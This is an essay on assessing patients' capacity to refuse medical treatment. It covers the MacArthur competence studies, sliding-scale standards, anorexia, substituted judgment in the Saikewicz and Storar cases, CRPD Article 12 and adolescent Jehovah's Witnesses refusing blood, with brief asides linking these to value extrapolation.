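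The researchers used three main tests. To test understanding, a researcher described an illness and its treatments, first straight through and then a paragraph at a time, and participants explained the information back in their own words. To test reasoning, the researcher asked them to recommend a treatment for a fictional patient and give their reasons, then solve small problems about probabilities and rankings. The appreciation test, given only to patients, measured whether they acknowledged the symptoms in their own records and accepted that treatment might help. A patient who denied that treatment could help got a low score only if he rigidly maintained this when the researcher presented hypothetical cases.

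The table gives the percentage of each group whose scores counted as impaired, from Grisso and Appelbaum.

| Group | Understanding | Reasoning | Appreciation | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28.0 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 52 |
| Depression | 5.4 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 24 |
| Heart disease | 7.3 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Community | 2.4 | 2.0 | not tested | 4 |

Almost everyone in each group could express a choice. About three quarters of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on any single ability, so the diagnosis is a reason to assess a patient's capacity but does not by itself show that the patient lacks it.

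More surprisingly, the last column shows that 52 per cent of the patients with schizophrenia failed at least one test. That is close to the 58 per cent or so we would expect if failures on the different tests were unrelated. The figure would have been about 28 per cent if the same patients had failed every test, and about 75 per cent if no patient had failed more than one. Hardly any of the depressed patients failed more than one test, since the percentages work out at 23 failed tests among 22 people. A court that requires only understanding would therefore take decisions away from largely different people than a court that requires only appreciation. The standard varies between jurisdictions in the United States, so a patient's right to refuse treatment there could depend on where she fell ill.

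These figures probably understate the problem, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study. They also don't measure legal incapacity. Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning low enough that fewer than 5 per cent of any community group would fall below them. A judge might well find that a low scorer could make a simple decision.

The study gives some support to the duty to help. Patients with schizophrenia averaged 4.7 out of 10 for understanding after hearing the information straight through, and 6.2 after hearing it in parts. By then they had heard everything twice, so the repetition may have helped as much as splitting up the information. A minority of severely disturbed patients still did badly.

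Grisso and Appelbaum also cite research in which only about 7 per cent of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment. A far higher share of the patients with schizophrenia in their own study had impaired abilities, so most impaired patients must be agreeing to what their doctors propose, and doctors usually don't question the capacity of patients who agree.

These tests may miss depression in another way. A depressed man can understand that a treatment is risky, accept that the risk applies to him, and not mind, because he no longer cares much about himself. Critics of the four-abilities test argue that his mood undermines his decision even if his scores are normal. But it is hard to say when an emotion has this effect without first judging the choice to be bad. Emotions also help people decide, since someone who felt nothing would have no reason to choose anything.

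Grisso and Appelbaum later worked with a colleague, Hill-Fotouhi, to develop a shorter test for everyday use. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) covers the same four abilities, but the clinician asks about the patient's own illness and treatment instead of a fictional person's. It became the most widely used test of its kind.

### Requiring more capacity when more is at stake

Thorpe relied on *Re T*, a Court of Appeal case from 1992. T, who had no mental illness, signed a form saying that she did not want blood. Her mother, who was a Jehovah's Witness, had influenced her, and T may not have realised that she could die without a transfusion. The court allowed her doctors to give her the transfusion. Lord Donaldson described what philosophers call a sliding scale. He said doctors should consider whether a patient's capacity has fallen below the level needed for a refusal of that importance, since some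 refusals put life at risk and others do not.

A little algebra shows how the scale works. Let $p$ be the chance that a patient with a certain level of ability makes a choice that defeats her own aims, $h$ the harm if she does, and $a$ the wrong done to her by overruling her. If we let her decide whenever the expected harm is smaller than the wrong of overruling her, the rule is

$$p\,h < a, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{a}{h}.$$

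If $a$ is 1, we would accept a 50 per cent chance of error when wrongly refusing treatment does a harm of 2, as with a cream for a rash, but only a 2 per cent chance when it does a harm of 50, as with antibiotics for blood poisoning. A patient with a 10 per cent chance of error may then refuse the cream but not the antibiotics.

She may, however, accept the antibiotics. If accepting them by mistake would do a harm of only 1, she needs very little ability to say yes. So at the same time, with the same understanding of the facts, she has the capacity to accept the treatment but not to refuse it. Culver and Gert object that one point of finding a patient competent is to let her decide either way. She hardly has a right to decide if she loses it by giving the wrong answer. Her abilities are also the same whichever answer she gives, and only the consequences of a mistake differ.

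Defenders of the scale reply that doctors test capacity to balance freedom against protection. If only freedom mattered, doctors would follow the wishes of any patient who could express them. Since the test already balances the two, it makes sense to set the bar higher where a mistake would do more damage.

This reply justifies taking more care over dangerous decisions, but it doesn't settle who estimates the harm. C thought life without a foot was worse than death. By his values, wrongly consenting to the amputation was the greater danger, so the scale should have required more capacity to consent than to refuse. His doctors' values implied the opposite. The scale therefore makes the test depend on the assessor's values, although the test is supposed to be neutral between values. Rawls avoided this problem by refusing to define competent judges by their conclusions.

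One could instead set a higher standard of capacity for the whole decision, so that a patient who can't refuse the antibiotics can't validly consent to them either. This is more even-handed, but it would also cover the many impaired patients who now simply agree to treatment, and Grisso and Appelbaum warn that sending all such cases to court would be expensive and delay treatment. The approach in *Re C* is milder in practice. The outside psychiatrist gave C's autonomy less weight the more impaired C was and weighed it against the value of preserving his life, but still sided with C.

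### Anorexia and values that come from an illness

Schizophrenia often involves false beliefs, which the test for appreciation can detect. But anorexia nervosa can change what a patient cares about without impairing her understanding of the medical facts.

*Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (Tan, Hope and colleagues, 2006) draws on interviews with ten patients and eight sets of parents. (Jacinta Tan, the lead researcher, is not the Tan who wrote about preferences in AI.) The patients were girls and young women aged 13 to 21, some young enough to fall under the law's separate rules on minors. They also took the MacCAT-T and did about as well as healthy people. Yet most clearly intended to go on losing weight. They said thinness mattered more to them than family, friends, education, work and even life, including things that had once mattered more to them than thinness.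 One patient said she did not really want to die: "it's just I wanted to lose weight, that was the main thing."

Ten patients are too few to show how common such views are, but they do show that someone can have excellent scores and still be starving to death for a goal that she might not have without the illness. Jacinta Tan and her colleagues proposed that assessors take account of "pathological values", values that a mental disorder has produced. On this view, the illness has interfered with the patient's decision even if she understands, appreciates and reasons as well as anyone. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood also has unusual values that may lead to her death, but they come from her religion.

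The proposal is attractive for value extrapolation, which already corrects for ignorance and panic and could correct for anorexia in the same way. But it requires us to know which values the illness caused. Doctors diagnose anorexia partly by the desire to be extremely thin, so saying that anorexia causes this desire comes close to saying that the desire causes itself. A value can also still be a good guide if an illness produced it. A man who survives cancer may care less about money afterwards, and nobody would restore his old ambition against his will.

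The more worrying charge is that the label gives assessors a respectable way to reject values they dislike. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports criticism of assessments that presume incapacity because the patient has anorexia and ignore her own reasoning. A survey gives some ground for the worry. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 per cent of respondents agreed at least slightly that anorexia "almost certainly" compromised the competence of a fictional patient who understood the risks. Yet when clinicians assessed 70 women with anorexia in a study by Elzakkers and colleagues, they found diminished capacity in only 24. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites this result against any blanket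 rule. Supporters of the proposal can answer that they would expect a low count, because ordinary assessments miss pathological values. But if no ordinary assessment could count against the proposal, it is hard to see what evidence could.

A public observer at a hearing about a patient called Pam raised the same problem. In the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024), the observer recalled how eloquently Pam had put her case and wondered whether any patient with anorexia could ever pass the capacity test. According to the article, the illness profoundly affects thinking about food and weight but leaves other kinds of thinking, such as thinking about money, relatively unharmed. This fits the rule that capacity is assessed one decision at a time, but it does little to resolve the observer's doubt, because treatment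 for anorexia is nearly always about food and weight.

The psychiatrist Scott Kim offers one of the more careful versions of the proposal. An assessor would ask whether the values behind a refusal are out of character for the patient, and then whether they arose with the disorder. Someone who stops taking her antidepressants and three weeks later wants to die would raise suspicion on both counts. Kim does not think a yes to both questions is enough to establish incapacity. His method compares the patient with her own past instead of with what the assessor finds sensible, which answers much of the charge. But in anorexia there is often little to compare with, because many patients fall ill before they have settled adult values. Some also regard the illness as part of who they are, so an assessor who calls their values inauthentic has to overrule them about that too.

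Hope, Tan and others later suggested that the values a patient states may not be ones she already held. A patient can feel fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. When her doctor presses her for a reason, the only consistent one she can give is that she would rather risk death than gain weight. She may have invented this preference during the conversation, in which case overriding it would not override a value she had before. Unlike the original proposal, this suggestion explains how the illness damages the decision itself, though it gives assessors no easy way to tell a patient caught in such an illusion from one who means what she says.

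English courts have mostly looked at loss of control. *Problems of Control* traces this through several judgments. In one, a judge found that a woman called E lacked capacity because an obsessive fear of weight gain "overpowers all other thoughts". Some of the patients in Jacinta Tan's studies also found it very hard to eat or accept treatment even when they wanted to. Loss of control does not cover patients who have no wish to eat, but where it applies it is a better ground for finding incapacity than pathological values, because an assessor can find out whether a patient is able to eat when she wants to without having any opinion about thinness.

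A finding that a patient has lost control can still rest on her diagnosis. In 2012 the judge in E's case ruled that doctors could feed her by force, although she had made two advance decisions against treatment. One criticism of the ruling is that the judge inferred from her anorexia that she lacked capacity, both at the hearing and when she made those decisions. If that inference were sound, someone who had been ill since her early teens could never write a valid advance directive, however calm she was when she wrote it.

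Some patients later approve of treatment that doctors forced on them, according to earlier research cited in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010), which interviewed 29 young women about compulsion. A recovered patient's gratitude is some evidence that her refusal did not express what she cared about most. But the treatment also changed the values she now judges it by, just as Ella's upbringing would shape her opinion of that upbringing. Her approval would count for more if she had held the same values before she became ill, but a woman who fell ill at thirteen may never have had the chance to form them.

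## People who never had capacity: the Saikewicz case

In April 1976, doctors found that Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man who was otherwise strong and healthy, had an incurable leukaemia. He had a profound intellectual disability and had never been able to make a medical decision. A judge put his mental age at about two years and eight months, and he communicated through gestures and grunts. He had lived in Massachusetts state institutions since 1923. The state school that looked after him asked a court to appoint a guardian, because somebody had to decide about chemotherapy. The only relatives who could be found, two sisters, did not want to be involved.

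Liacos (1977), writing for the state's highest court in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, set out the medical evidence. Chemotherapy gave Saikewicz a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, which would probably last between 2 and 13 months. Without it he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain. The drugs would make him sicker at first, with nausea, anaemia and a risk of infection, and he might need a drip for up to five days at a time. He would not know why this was happening. His doctors expected him to pull at the needles, so staff would probably have to restrain him, and restraint could lead to pneumonia.

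A guardian ad litem, whom a court appoints to represent someone in a particular case, advised against treatment, and two of Saikewicz's doctors agreed. The judge recognised that chemotherapy might lengthen Saikewicz's life and that most people who can choose accept it, but found the points against it stronger and ordered that he should not have it. The highest court upheld the order in July. Saikewicz died without pain in September of pneumonia, a complication of the leukaemia. The court published its reasons the following year.

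### What Saikewicz would have chosen

Liacos held that people without capacity have the same right as capable patients to refuse treatment that would only prolong life, because the law would otherwise force on them treatment that others can refuse. Saikewicz could not exercise this right himself, so a court had to exercise it for him. Liacos wanted the decision to follow "the wants and needs of the individual involved" as accurately as possible, even if most people would think it unwise. The court should therefore reach the decision that Saikewicz would have made if he were competent and took his "present and future incompetency" into account.

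The qualification changes the answer. If we only improved Saikewicz's understanding, as a simple extrapolation might, we would get a 67-year-old man who knows what leukaemia is, and most such men accept chemotherapy. But the real Saikewicz would receive the treatment, and he would feel the pain without knowing that it was meant to help him. The qualification requires the imagined chooser to decide for the real Saikewicz. This rule is useful for value extrapolation in general, because what an improved version of someone would want for himself may be bad for the actual person.

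Liacos illustrated the point by asking whether most people would choose chemotherapy if they knew only that something strange and painful would happen to them, in an unfamiliar place and perhaps under restraint, for benefits they could not understand. Presumably they would not, but they would also refuse an operation for appendicitis on those terms. The people in his question are as ignorant as Saikewicz, whereas the court's standard calls for a hypothetical person who understands the treatment and foresees that he will soon stop understanding it. Only someone with that understanding can distinguish chemotherapy from an appendix operation, so the standard is better than the illustration.

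This second chooser retains little of Saikewicz beyond his age, his illness and the fear he would feel if staff took him away from familiar surroundings. His lack of understanding is included only as a fact about the patient. The ability to compare the options comes from outside him, as does the value of living longer, which Liacos weighed the same for Saikewicz as for anybody else.

The chooser also needs to know how much suffering a longer life is worth. Let $p$ be the chance of remission and $m$ its length in months. Let $t$ be the length of the treatment in months, and $k$ the number of good months that would make up for one month of it. Ignoring the chance that the treatment kills him early, he should accept if

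$$p\,m > k\,t.$$

At the midpoints of the judge's ranges, a 35 per cent chance of 7.5 months, the left side is about 2.6. If the treatment takes a month, someone who wants two good months for each bad one would accept it, and someone who wants three would refuse. The doctors could estimate everything in this formula except $k$, which is a value judgment. The judge had to supply $k$ because it could not be determined from the evidence about Saikewicz.

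When English judges first used substituted judgment, they could look for evidence in the person's past. In 1816 a court allowed a gift from the estate of a man named Hinde by acting on the motives that would have moved him. Hinde was legally a lunatic, a category that *Tipping the Scales* (1999), a law review article on the doctrine, contrasts with people who were incapable from birth. A lunatic might have spent decades running his own affairs, so a judge could find out whom he had been generous to. Liacos also relied on the 1976 case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state. Her father could draw on years of closeness when he decided about her respirator, but Saikewicz left nobody any such record.

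### Snow in summer

New York's highest court rejected this reasoning in the case of John Storar, who was 52 and had a mental age of about 18 months. He had terminal bladder cancer and was losing so much blood that he needed a transfusion every 8 to 15 days. His mother, who visited him almost daily, allowed the transfusions for several weeks and then asked the doctors to stop. Storar plainly disliked the transfusions, and she believed he would want them to end. The trial judge and the first appeal court agreed with her. The appeal court cited Saikewicz and held, in *In re Storar*, that he had "the same right to refuse such treatment". The highest court reversed that decision after Storar had died.

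In *Eichner v. Dillon*, which decided Storar's case and another, Wachtler (1981) called it unrealistic to ask what Storar would want if he were competent. An expert witness had compared the question to asking, "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

The objection is that giving a person capacity would change the rest of him too. If Storar had been able to weigh up transfusions, he would have had some fifty years of talking, reading and making plans, and no fact settles whether he would have become, say, a monk or a bookmaker. The baby Ella also had many possible adult selves, but one of them will eventually exist and be able to object to how she was raised. Storar was never going to have a capable self. The same is true of anyone with severe brain damage from birth, and CEV has no clear starting point for them either.

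The other patient in the judgment had once had capacity. Brother Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, was in a vegetative state after an operation went wrong. Years before, he had discussed the Quinlan case with his community and said he would not want any of this "extraordinary business" for himself. He repeated this about two months before he went into hospital. The court found the evidence clear and convincing and allowed his respirator to be removed. It had no such evidence about Storar, so it treated him as an infant. A parent may choose between reasonable treatments for a child but may not refuse one that saves the child's life. Wachtler accepted an expert's comparison of the transfusions to food, because they would not cure the cancer but would prevent an earlier death from loss of blood.

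This is a strict kind of best-interests decision, which nearly always favors keeping the patient alive. It avoids having to imagine a competent version of the patient, but it can be cruel. Sheila Pouliot, a 47-year-old New Yorker with a profound disability since birth, could never have given clear and convincing evidence of a wish to refuse treatment. According to a later New York court decision, she therefore had to undergo treatment that made her death long and needlessly painful. After a public outcry, the state legislature changed the law. New York Appellate Digest's *Decision to Withdraw Life Support from a Developmentally Disabled Man* (2018) reports that an appeal court has since applied the new rules and upheld the withdrawal of life support from an 80-year-old man in a vegetative state.

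Pouliot's death is the best evidence for Liacos's argument from equality. If only people who once had capacity can be spared painful and futile treatment, the law is harshest to the people who understand least. Liacos also had a partial answer to the remark about snow. He quoted the legal scholar John Robertson, who took from Rawls the idea that we should act for others as we have reason to believe they would choose for themselves if they could reason. If we don't know their preferences, Robertson would use those of a reasonable person in their situation. If the patient became competent and found we had guessed wrong, he could still agree that we had treated him fairly, provided our reasons were good.

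Robertson's version does not need a fact about who Storar would have been, but it gives up most of what made substituted judgment attractive. "A reasonable person in his situation" has the values of reasonable people, and a decision based on those values is hard to distinguish from a best-interests decision that takes suffering seriously. The guardian ad litem in Saikewicz's case wrote that leaving him untreated would be in his best interests, and the court reached the same result from the same evidence. Whether the decision is called substituted judgment or best interests still affects how easily other people can challenge it.

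A judge who says a patient would have refused treatment attributes the decision to someone who cannot deny it, and avoids having to defend the claim that refusal is best for the patient. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), which Liacos cited with approval, a Kentucky court let surgeons take a kidney from a man without capacity. It reasoned that he and the recipient would both benefit, so it could presume he would have agreed.

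### Article 12 and the best interpretation

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force since 2008, takes the argument from equality much further. Its Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets legal capacity in the article as holding rights and being able to exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. The committee accepts that mental capacity varies from person to person but denies that a lack of it can justify taking away legal capacity.

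This rules out the kind of test that English courts use. The committee objects that such tests fall unequally on disabled people and depend on an assessor being able to judge how another person's mind works. It wants to replace them with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with whatever help they need. That help could be a trusted friend, plainer information or someone who can interpret an unusual way of communicating, even one that very few people understand. For Saikewicz, it would have meant looking for a staff member who could read his gestures.

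If nobody can work out what the person wants after significant efforts, the committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about best interests. Unlike the Saikewicz standard, this starts from what the actual person has shown, in whatever form, and does not require the interpreter to imagine him competent.

Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, agrees that the law should give more weight to what people with impaired capacity want, but she thinks the fallback fails in the hardest cases. Without other information, we can safely assume that someone wants to be warm, comfortable and well fed, but we may not know whether they would want chemotherapy. She cites the philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has profound impairments. When Sesha is ill, neither her mother nor the carer who has looked after her for years can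 tell what hurts. An interpreter who must answer anyway may present his own decision as the person's. Donnelly regards this as a hidden use of power and compares it to what went wrong with substituted judgment in the United States.

One reply to Donnelly is that interpreters should have to explain how they reached their interpretation, so that others can dispute it. *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* (Skowron, 2019) distinguishes the best interpretation from the true one, though people often treat them as the same. This helps, since the most reasonable interpretation available can still be wrong, but it doesn't fully answer Donnelly. When there is almost no evidence, several interpretations will be equally reasonable, and interpreters will choose between them based on their own values.

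Sometimes it is unclear whether a clearly expressed wish is the person's own. 39 Essex Chambers describe a Finnish case in which a man with an intellectual disability disagreed with the mentor the authorities had appointed for him. The Finnish courts refused to replace the mentor, partly because they doubted whether the man's opinion was his own or that of his foster parents. The committee wants safeguards against undue influence, but it also insists on the right to take risks and make mistakes. To apply both, somebody has to judge whether a wish is the person's own, which is close to the inspection of minds that the committee objects to.

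Will and preference can also conflict. The committee does not define either word, but a common reading is that a person's will is their settled commitments and a preference is what they want at the moment. For example, a woman who has always wanted to stay in her own home may refuse this week to let in the plumber who could keep it habitable. Some commentators would weigh each wish by how clear and reliable it is. This is sensible, but it brings back a version of the capacity test in which capacity is a matter of degree. It also helps little with someone like Storar, who had plenty of preferences but perhaps no will in this sense.

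Donnelly's example is a person who lives in extreme self-neglect and refuses all help and contact. She thinks respect for dignity can require others to step in, so she would keep some substitute decision-making, under strict oversight, and openly call it that. *Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights* similarly argues that hard cases may need a substitute decision-maker to protect the person's human rights. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Will, preferences and rights* proposed human rights as the guide when nobody can determine what the person wants. This would not have settled much in Storar's case, because his right to life favoured the transfusions and his right to bodily integrity counted against holding him down for them.

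Legislators have moved part of the way towards the committee's position. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 replaced the term "best interests" with a list of principles, although Donnelly notes that it still used the vague word "benefit". The English Act of 2005 keeps best interests but requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings. Judges have given these very different weight. In one case the Court of Appeal set aside a man's consistent wish to live in the community because he might seriously injure himself there. The committee has not softened its position. The International Disability Alliance's *Article 12 CRPD* (2025), a collection of the committee's findings, shows that the committee still cited the general comment in 2025, when it criticised North Korea's guardianship laws.

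### Likes and attachments as evidence

Saikewicz and Storar never made a considered judgment in Rawls's sense, so a method that starts only from such judgments would have no starting point for either of them. But people can care about things without being able to give reasons, which also matters in dementia. A man who calms down when one particular nurse arrives, or who always goes back to the same bench, gives some evidence of what is good for him.

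Observers can make this evidence more reliable by doing some of the checking that the person cannot do. They can see whether he makes the same choice on different days, with different staff, and when he is not in pain or sedated. They can also offer him an alternative. A liking that persists through these checks is probably more than a passing impulse, although it may still reflect a narrow life. Saikewicz had lived at the same school since 1928, so he may have been attached to it in large part because he had never seen anywhere else.

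The evidence about Storar was more mixed than either side's conclusion suggests. After a transfusion he had the energy to feed himself, take walks, run about and steal cigarette butts, which he tried to eat. But his arm had to be tied down during transfusions, and the blood in his urine upset him. The trial judge in *Matter of Storar* thought he had made a "primitive connection" between the blood going in and the blood coming out. Storar was partly right, because the clots in his urine did get worse after each transfusion, but he probably did not connect the transfusions with being able to run.

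Correcting that mistake takes only Storar's own likes and dislikes and a fact about what transfusions do, not an imagined competent Storar. His dislike of the needle then counts against the treatment, and his pleasure in running counts for it. The judges disagreed about the balance. Wachtler stressed that Storar resumed most of his usual activities, while Judge Jones, who dissented in part, pointed to the finding that he left his room less often once the transfusions began. His carers could have helped settle this by keeping a diary.

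A diary could have shown that he wanted to run or to be left alone, but not whether he wanted to go on living. His mother, who knew him best, told the court she could not tell. Such a person's likes and dislikes are better evidence about how to treat him than about whether to prolong his life, because he can react to a needle or a nurse but not to the prospect of three more months.

Helping a patient get used to a treatment can change a life-or-death decision if that decision depends on how much the treatment would frighten him. Storar had learned to pull down his pyjama bottoms when his nurse came with his medicine, so a profound disability does not always prevent someone from getting used to a medical routine. Saikewicz's doctors predicted that he would fight the drip. Staff he knew could have sat with him through a short trial of it, although the judge had found that every delay would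 reduce his chances of remission.

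## Children: a fifteen-year-old's refusal of blood

Unlike Saikewicz, most children will one day be able to decide about their own treatment. People who decide for a child can therefore ask what the child will think of the decision as an adult. In the English case *Re E*, the patient faced the same choice at fifteen and again as an adult.

E was not quite 16 when he fell ill with leukaemia. The usual drugs also damage the bone marrow, so patients need blood transfusions while they take them. E and his parents refused transfusions because they were devout Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids accepting blood. In a public lecture, *To Die or Not to Die*, Ward (2016) described hearing the case as a judge on a Friday in September 1990. E's blood counts were so low that the hospital expected him to go blind or die of a heart attack or stroke before the cancer could kill him. The doctors wanted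 to give him blood by Monday.

Ward went to the hospital to meet E, who was already short of breath. He concluded that E did not understand enough about the pain and fear ahead of him, or about how it would feel to watch his family's distress. At about half past nine that night he authorised the transfusions, because he would not let the boy make a martyr of himself. The family dropped their appeal, E did not resist, and he recovered. Ward later arranged for E to meet the Spurs players, and the "light of life in his eyes" made Ward surer of his decision.

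Years later, Ward learned that E had relapsed, refused blood as an adult and died. Ward says this happened in E's mid-twenties, though other accounts say it was soon after he turned 18.

### What the second refusal shows

The second refusal is good evidence that the first was more than a teenager's passing enthusiasm. Ward had overruled E partly because E did not know what lay ahead. By the time of his relapse, E had been through leukaemia once and had seen what it did to his parents, and he still refused. If he had known this at 15, as an extrapolation might suppose, he would probably still have refused.

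It is much weaker evidence that the belief was his own in any deeper sense. E's parents brought him up in their faith, and that upbringing shaped both the boy and the man, so the man's belief adds little to the evidence from the boy's.

Some invented numbers show how little the second refusal tells us about whether he had examined his belief. Suppose there are three equally likely explanations of the refusal at 15: a passing enthusiasm, a belief he held only because he had never seriously considered another, and a belief he would have kept after considering several. Suppose a passing enthusiasm would lead to a second refusal 10 per cent of the time, an unexamined belief 80 per cent and an examined one 90 per cent. Given that he did refuse again, the probabilities become about 6 per cent for the enthusiasm, 44 per cent for the unexamined belief and 50 per cent for the examined one. The second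 refusal makes a passing enthusiasm unlikely but barely helps us choose between the other two. If E was only 18 when he refused again, it helps even less, because he had spent less time away from home.

The second refusal doesn't show that Ward was wrong either. Ward could not have known in 1990 whether E would keep his faith, and the transfusions gave E years in which he might have lost it. Another boy with the same beliefs might have left the religion at 20 and been glad to be alive.

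### Why a child may say yes but not no

Five years before *Re E*, the House of Lords considered in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (Fraser, Scarman and colleagues, 1985) whether a doctor could lawfully prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. The judges held, by three votes to two, that a child under 16 can have the capacity to consent. Lord Scarman set no age limit and asked whether the child had "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to make up her own mind on the matter. Lawyers call this Gillick competence. The MDU, which advises doctors, explains in its guidance *Gillick competence* that the test also applies to other medical treatment and that doctors assess competence separately for each decision.

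English courts can override a competent child's refusal of treatment, although many people had expected that a child competent to accept treatment could also refuse it. The Court of Appeal held this in *Re W*, which concerned a 16-year-old with anorexia, and one of the judges expressly approved Ward's decision about E. Patients of 16 and 17 have a statutory right to consent to treatment, and their parents cannot overrule that consent, but the statute gives them no matching right to refuse.

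Part of the explanation is technical. A doctor who treats someone without authority commits an assault, and for a patient under 18 that authority can come from more than one source. A competent girl's consent is enough, but if she refuses, a court can still authorise the treatment. A court cannot authorise treatment that an adult with capacity has refused.

This describes the rule without justifying it. The usual justification is that doctors recommend treatment they expect to help, so a child who wrongly agrees usually loses less than one who wrongly refuses. This applies the sliding scale to everyone under 18, and it has the same awkward result that a patient can decide only as long as she agrees to treatment. Lord Justice Nolan gave a better reason in *Re W*. He thought the court has a duty "to ensure so far as it can that children survive" to 18, when they can do as they like with their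 lives. Under this reasoning, the judge doesn't have to find anything wrong with the child's thinking.

The rule still treats similar patients very differently. C could refuse an amputation at 68 while believing that he was a great doctor. In 2021, X, a girl of nearly 16 with sickle cell disease who was by all accounts unusually mature, asked for the same right to refuse treatment, in her case blood. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old of treatment determinative?* reports that Sir James Munby upheld the existing law against her very broad challenge, but would not give the hospital a standing order for future crises because he wanted a judge to consider her welfare each time.

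Wilkinson, an Oxford medical ethicist, argues that letting young people refuse life-saving treatment amounts to granting them a right to die. He thinks there is no objective answer to when that right should begin, because it depends on when a society decides to stop protecting children from themselves. Dutch law ends that protection earlier than English law does. According to *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool*, Dutch parents decide for children under 12. For competent children aged 12 to 15, doctors need consent from the child as well as the parents. Patients count as adults in medical decisions from 16, an age E was months from reaching.

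### The rulings of 2021 and 2024

Later in 2021, two teenage Jehovah's Witnesses asked the Court of Appeal to recognise a strong presumption in favour of a mature minor's decision. 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) describes both cases. One was a girl with appendicitis, for whom bleeding to death was only a "very theoretical possibility". The other was a boy of seventeen and a half who had torn his spleen in a motorbike accident. Judges had authorised transfusions in case they were needed, but neither teenager had needed one.

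The Court of Appeal refused to recognise the presumption and said that only Parliament could remove the power to override, so *Re W* remained in place for refusal. A judge must weigh the preservation of life against personal autonomy and decide what is best for the young person, who may sincerely disagree. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Gillick competence, puberty-blockers and the Court of Appeal* reports that in the same year the court overturned a declaration of what children under 16 had to understand before they could consent to puberty-blocking drugs, which left *Gillick* in place for consent.

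Three years later, a judge applied the 2021 ruling and let the patient refuse blood. In *Re J (Blood Transfusion)*, Cobb (2024) considered an apprentice electrician aged 17 years and 7 months who needed keyhole surgery on a blocked kidney. J agreed to the operation but not to a transfusion if it went wrong. He told the court that he would feel "violated" and "tormented" if he woke to find he had been given blood. He had also signed an advance directive, but it was not binding because he was under 18. Cobb found the decision extremely finely balanced but concluded that it was in J's best interests to respect his refusal. The surgery succeeded without a transfusion.

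The low risk must have made this easier. The surgeon had done over 190 similar operations and could not remember giving a transfusion in any of them. If there were none, a true transfusion rate much above 1.6 per cent would be surprising. E, by contrast, was likely to die within days or weeks. But risk cannot explain everything, because the girl with appendicitis also faced a tiny risk and lost. Her judge had to rule on the day the hospital applied. Cobb had more time, and he heard J explain himself in the witness box after listening to the surgeons.

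Wheeler (2024), in *Jehovah's Witnesses*, a hospital's note on clinical law, counted only four reported English cases up to 2023 in which a hospital went to court because a capable child refused blood around surgery. He asked whether the courts were changing direction, but *Re J* is too little evidence to establish that they are. Cobb accepted that judges can override a competent refusal, and a boy in E's condition would very probably still receive blood.

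Cobb also found that J's views were "authentically his own, free from influence of his parents". J's parents had raised him as a Witness, so Cobb must have meant that nobody was pressing J to express these views. In an earlier case, a psychiatrist had worried that a girl used exactly the same phrases as her mother. Judges can look for rehearsed answers or a relative who will not leave the room, but they cannot remove the influence of upbringing from a child's views. If they tried, they would have to do the same for an atheist child who wants every available treatment.

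### How well adolescents decide

Weithorn and Campbell (1982), in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, described treatment problems to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21 and scored their answers against four legal standards of competence. One question, according to *Child's assent in research*, asked what happens if someone taking insulin misses an injection. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding and reasoning, but the options they chose were just as reasonable. With around 24 people at each age, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so the 14-year-olds may still have been somewhat less competent than the adults.

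Later work with a better test supports the same conclusion. *Involvement and Autonomy of Minors in Medical Settings* reports that Hein and colleagues adapted a version of the MacCAT-T for children whom doctors had asked to join medical research. They concluded that children older than about 11.2 years may generally be competent to consent to taking part.

Calm answers to an interviewer may not predict what a teenager does when upset or among friends. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) found that cognitive capacity, which includes abilities such as memory and reasoning, reached adult levels at about 16. Psychosocial maturity, which includes controlling impulses, thinking about the future and resisting peers, reached adult levels only after 18. The study covered 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in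 eleven countries, according to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*. An earlier analysis of more than 900 people had found a similar gap.

Icenogle and colleagues compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up, so some of the difference could be between generations. They conclude that the law can reasonably set a lower age for decisions that people make deliberately and a higher one for decisions where emotion or the presence of others matters more. This resembles Rawls's filter for occasions, since the same 16-year-old may judge well when talking calmly with a doctor but poorly when out late with her friends.

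E was breathless and frightened when he refused blood, with weeping relatives around him, but he was applying a belief he had held for years in much calmer circumstances. The findings give more reason to distrust a wish that first appears in a crisis than one that predates it. Resisting peers is also different from resisting parents or a congregation, and E's friends at Spurs were presumably not urging him to refuse blood.

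### Asking the adult

An extrapolation could start from E's own judgment at 15 and add the knowledge he lacked. The evidence on reasoning supports this approach for many adolescents, and in E's case the result would probably still be a refusal. The approach works less well for a six-year-old, who can say what she wants for her birthday but not whether she will one day want children.

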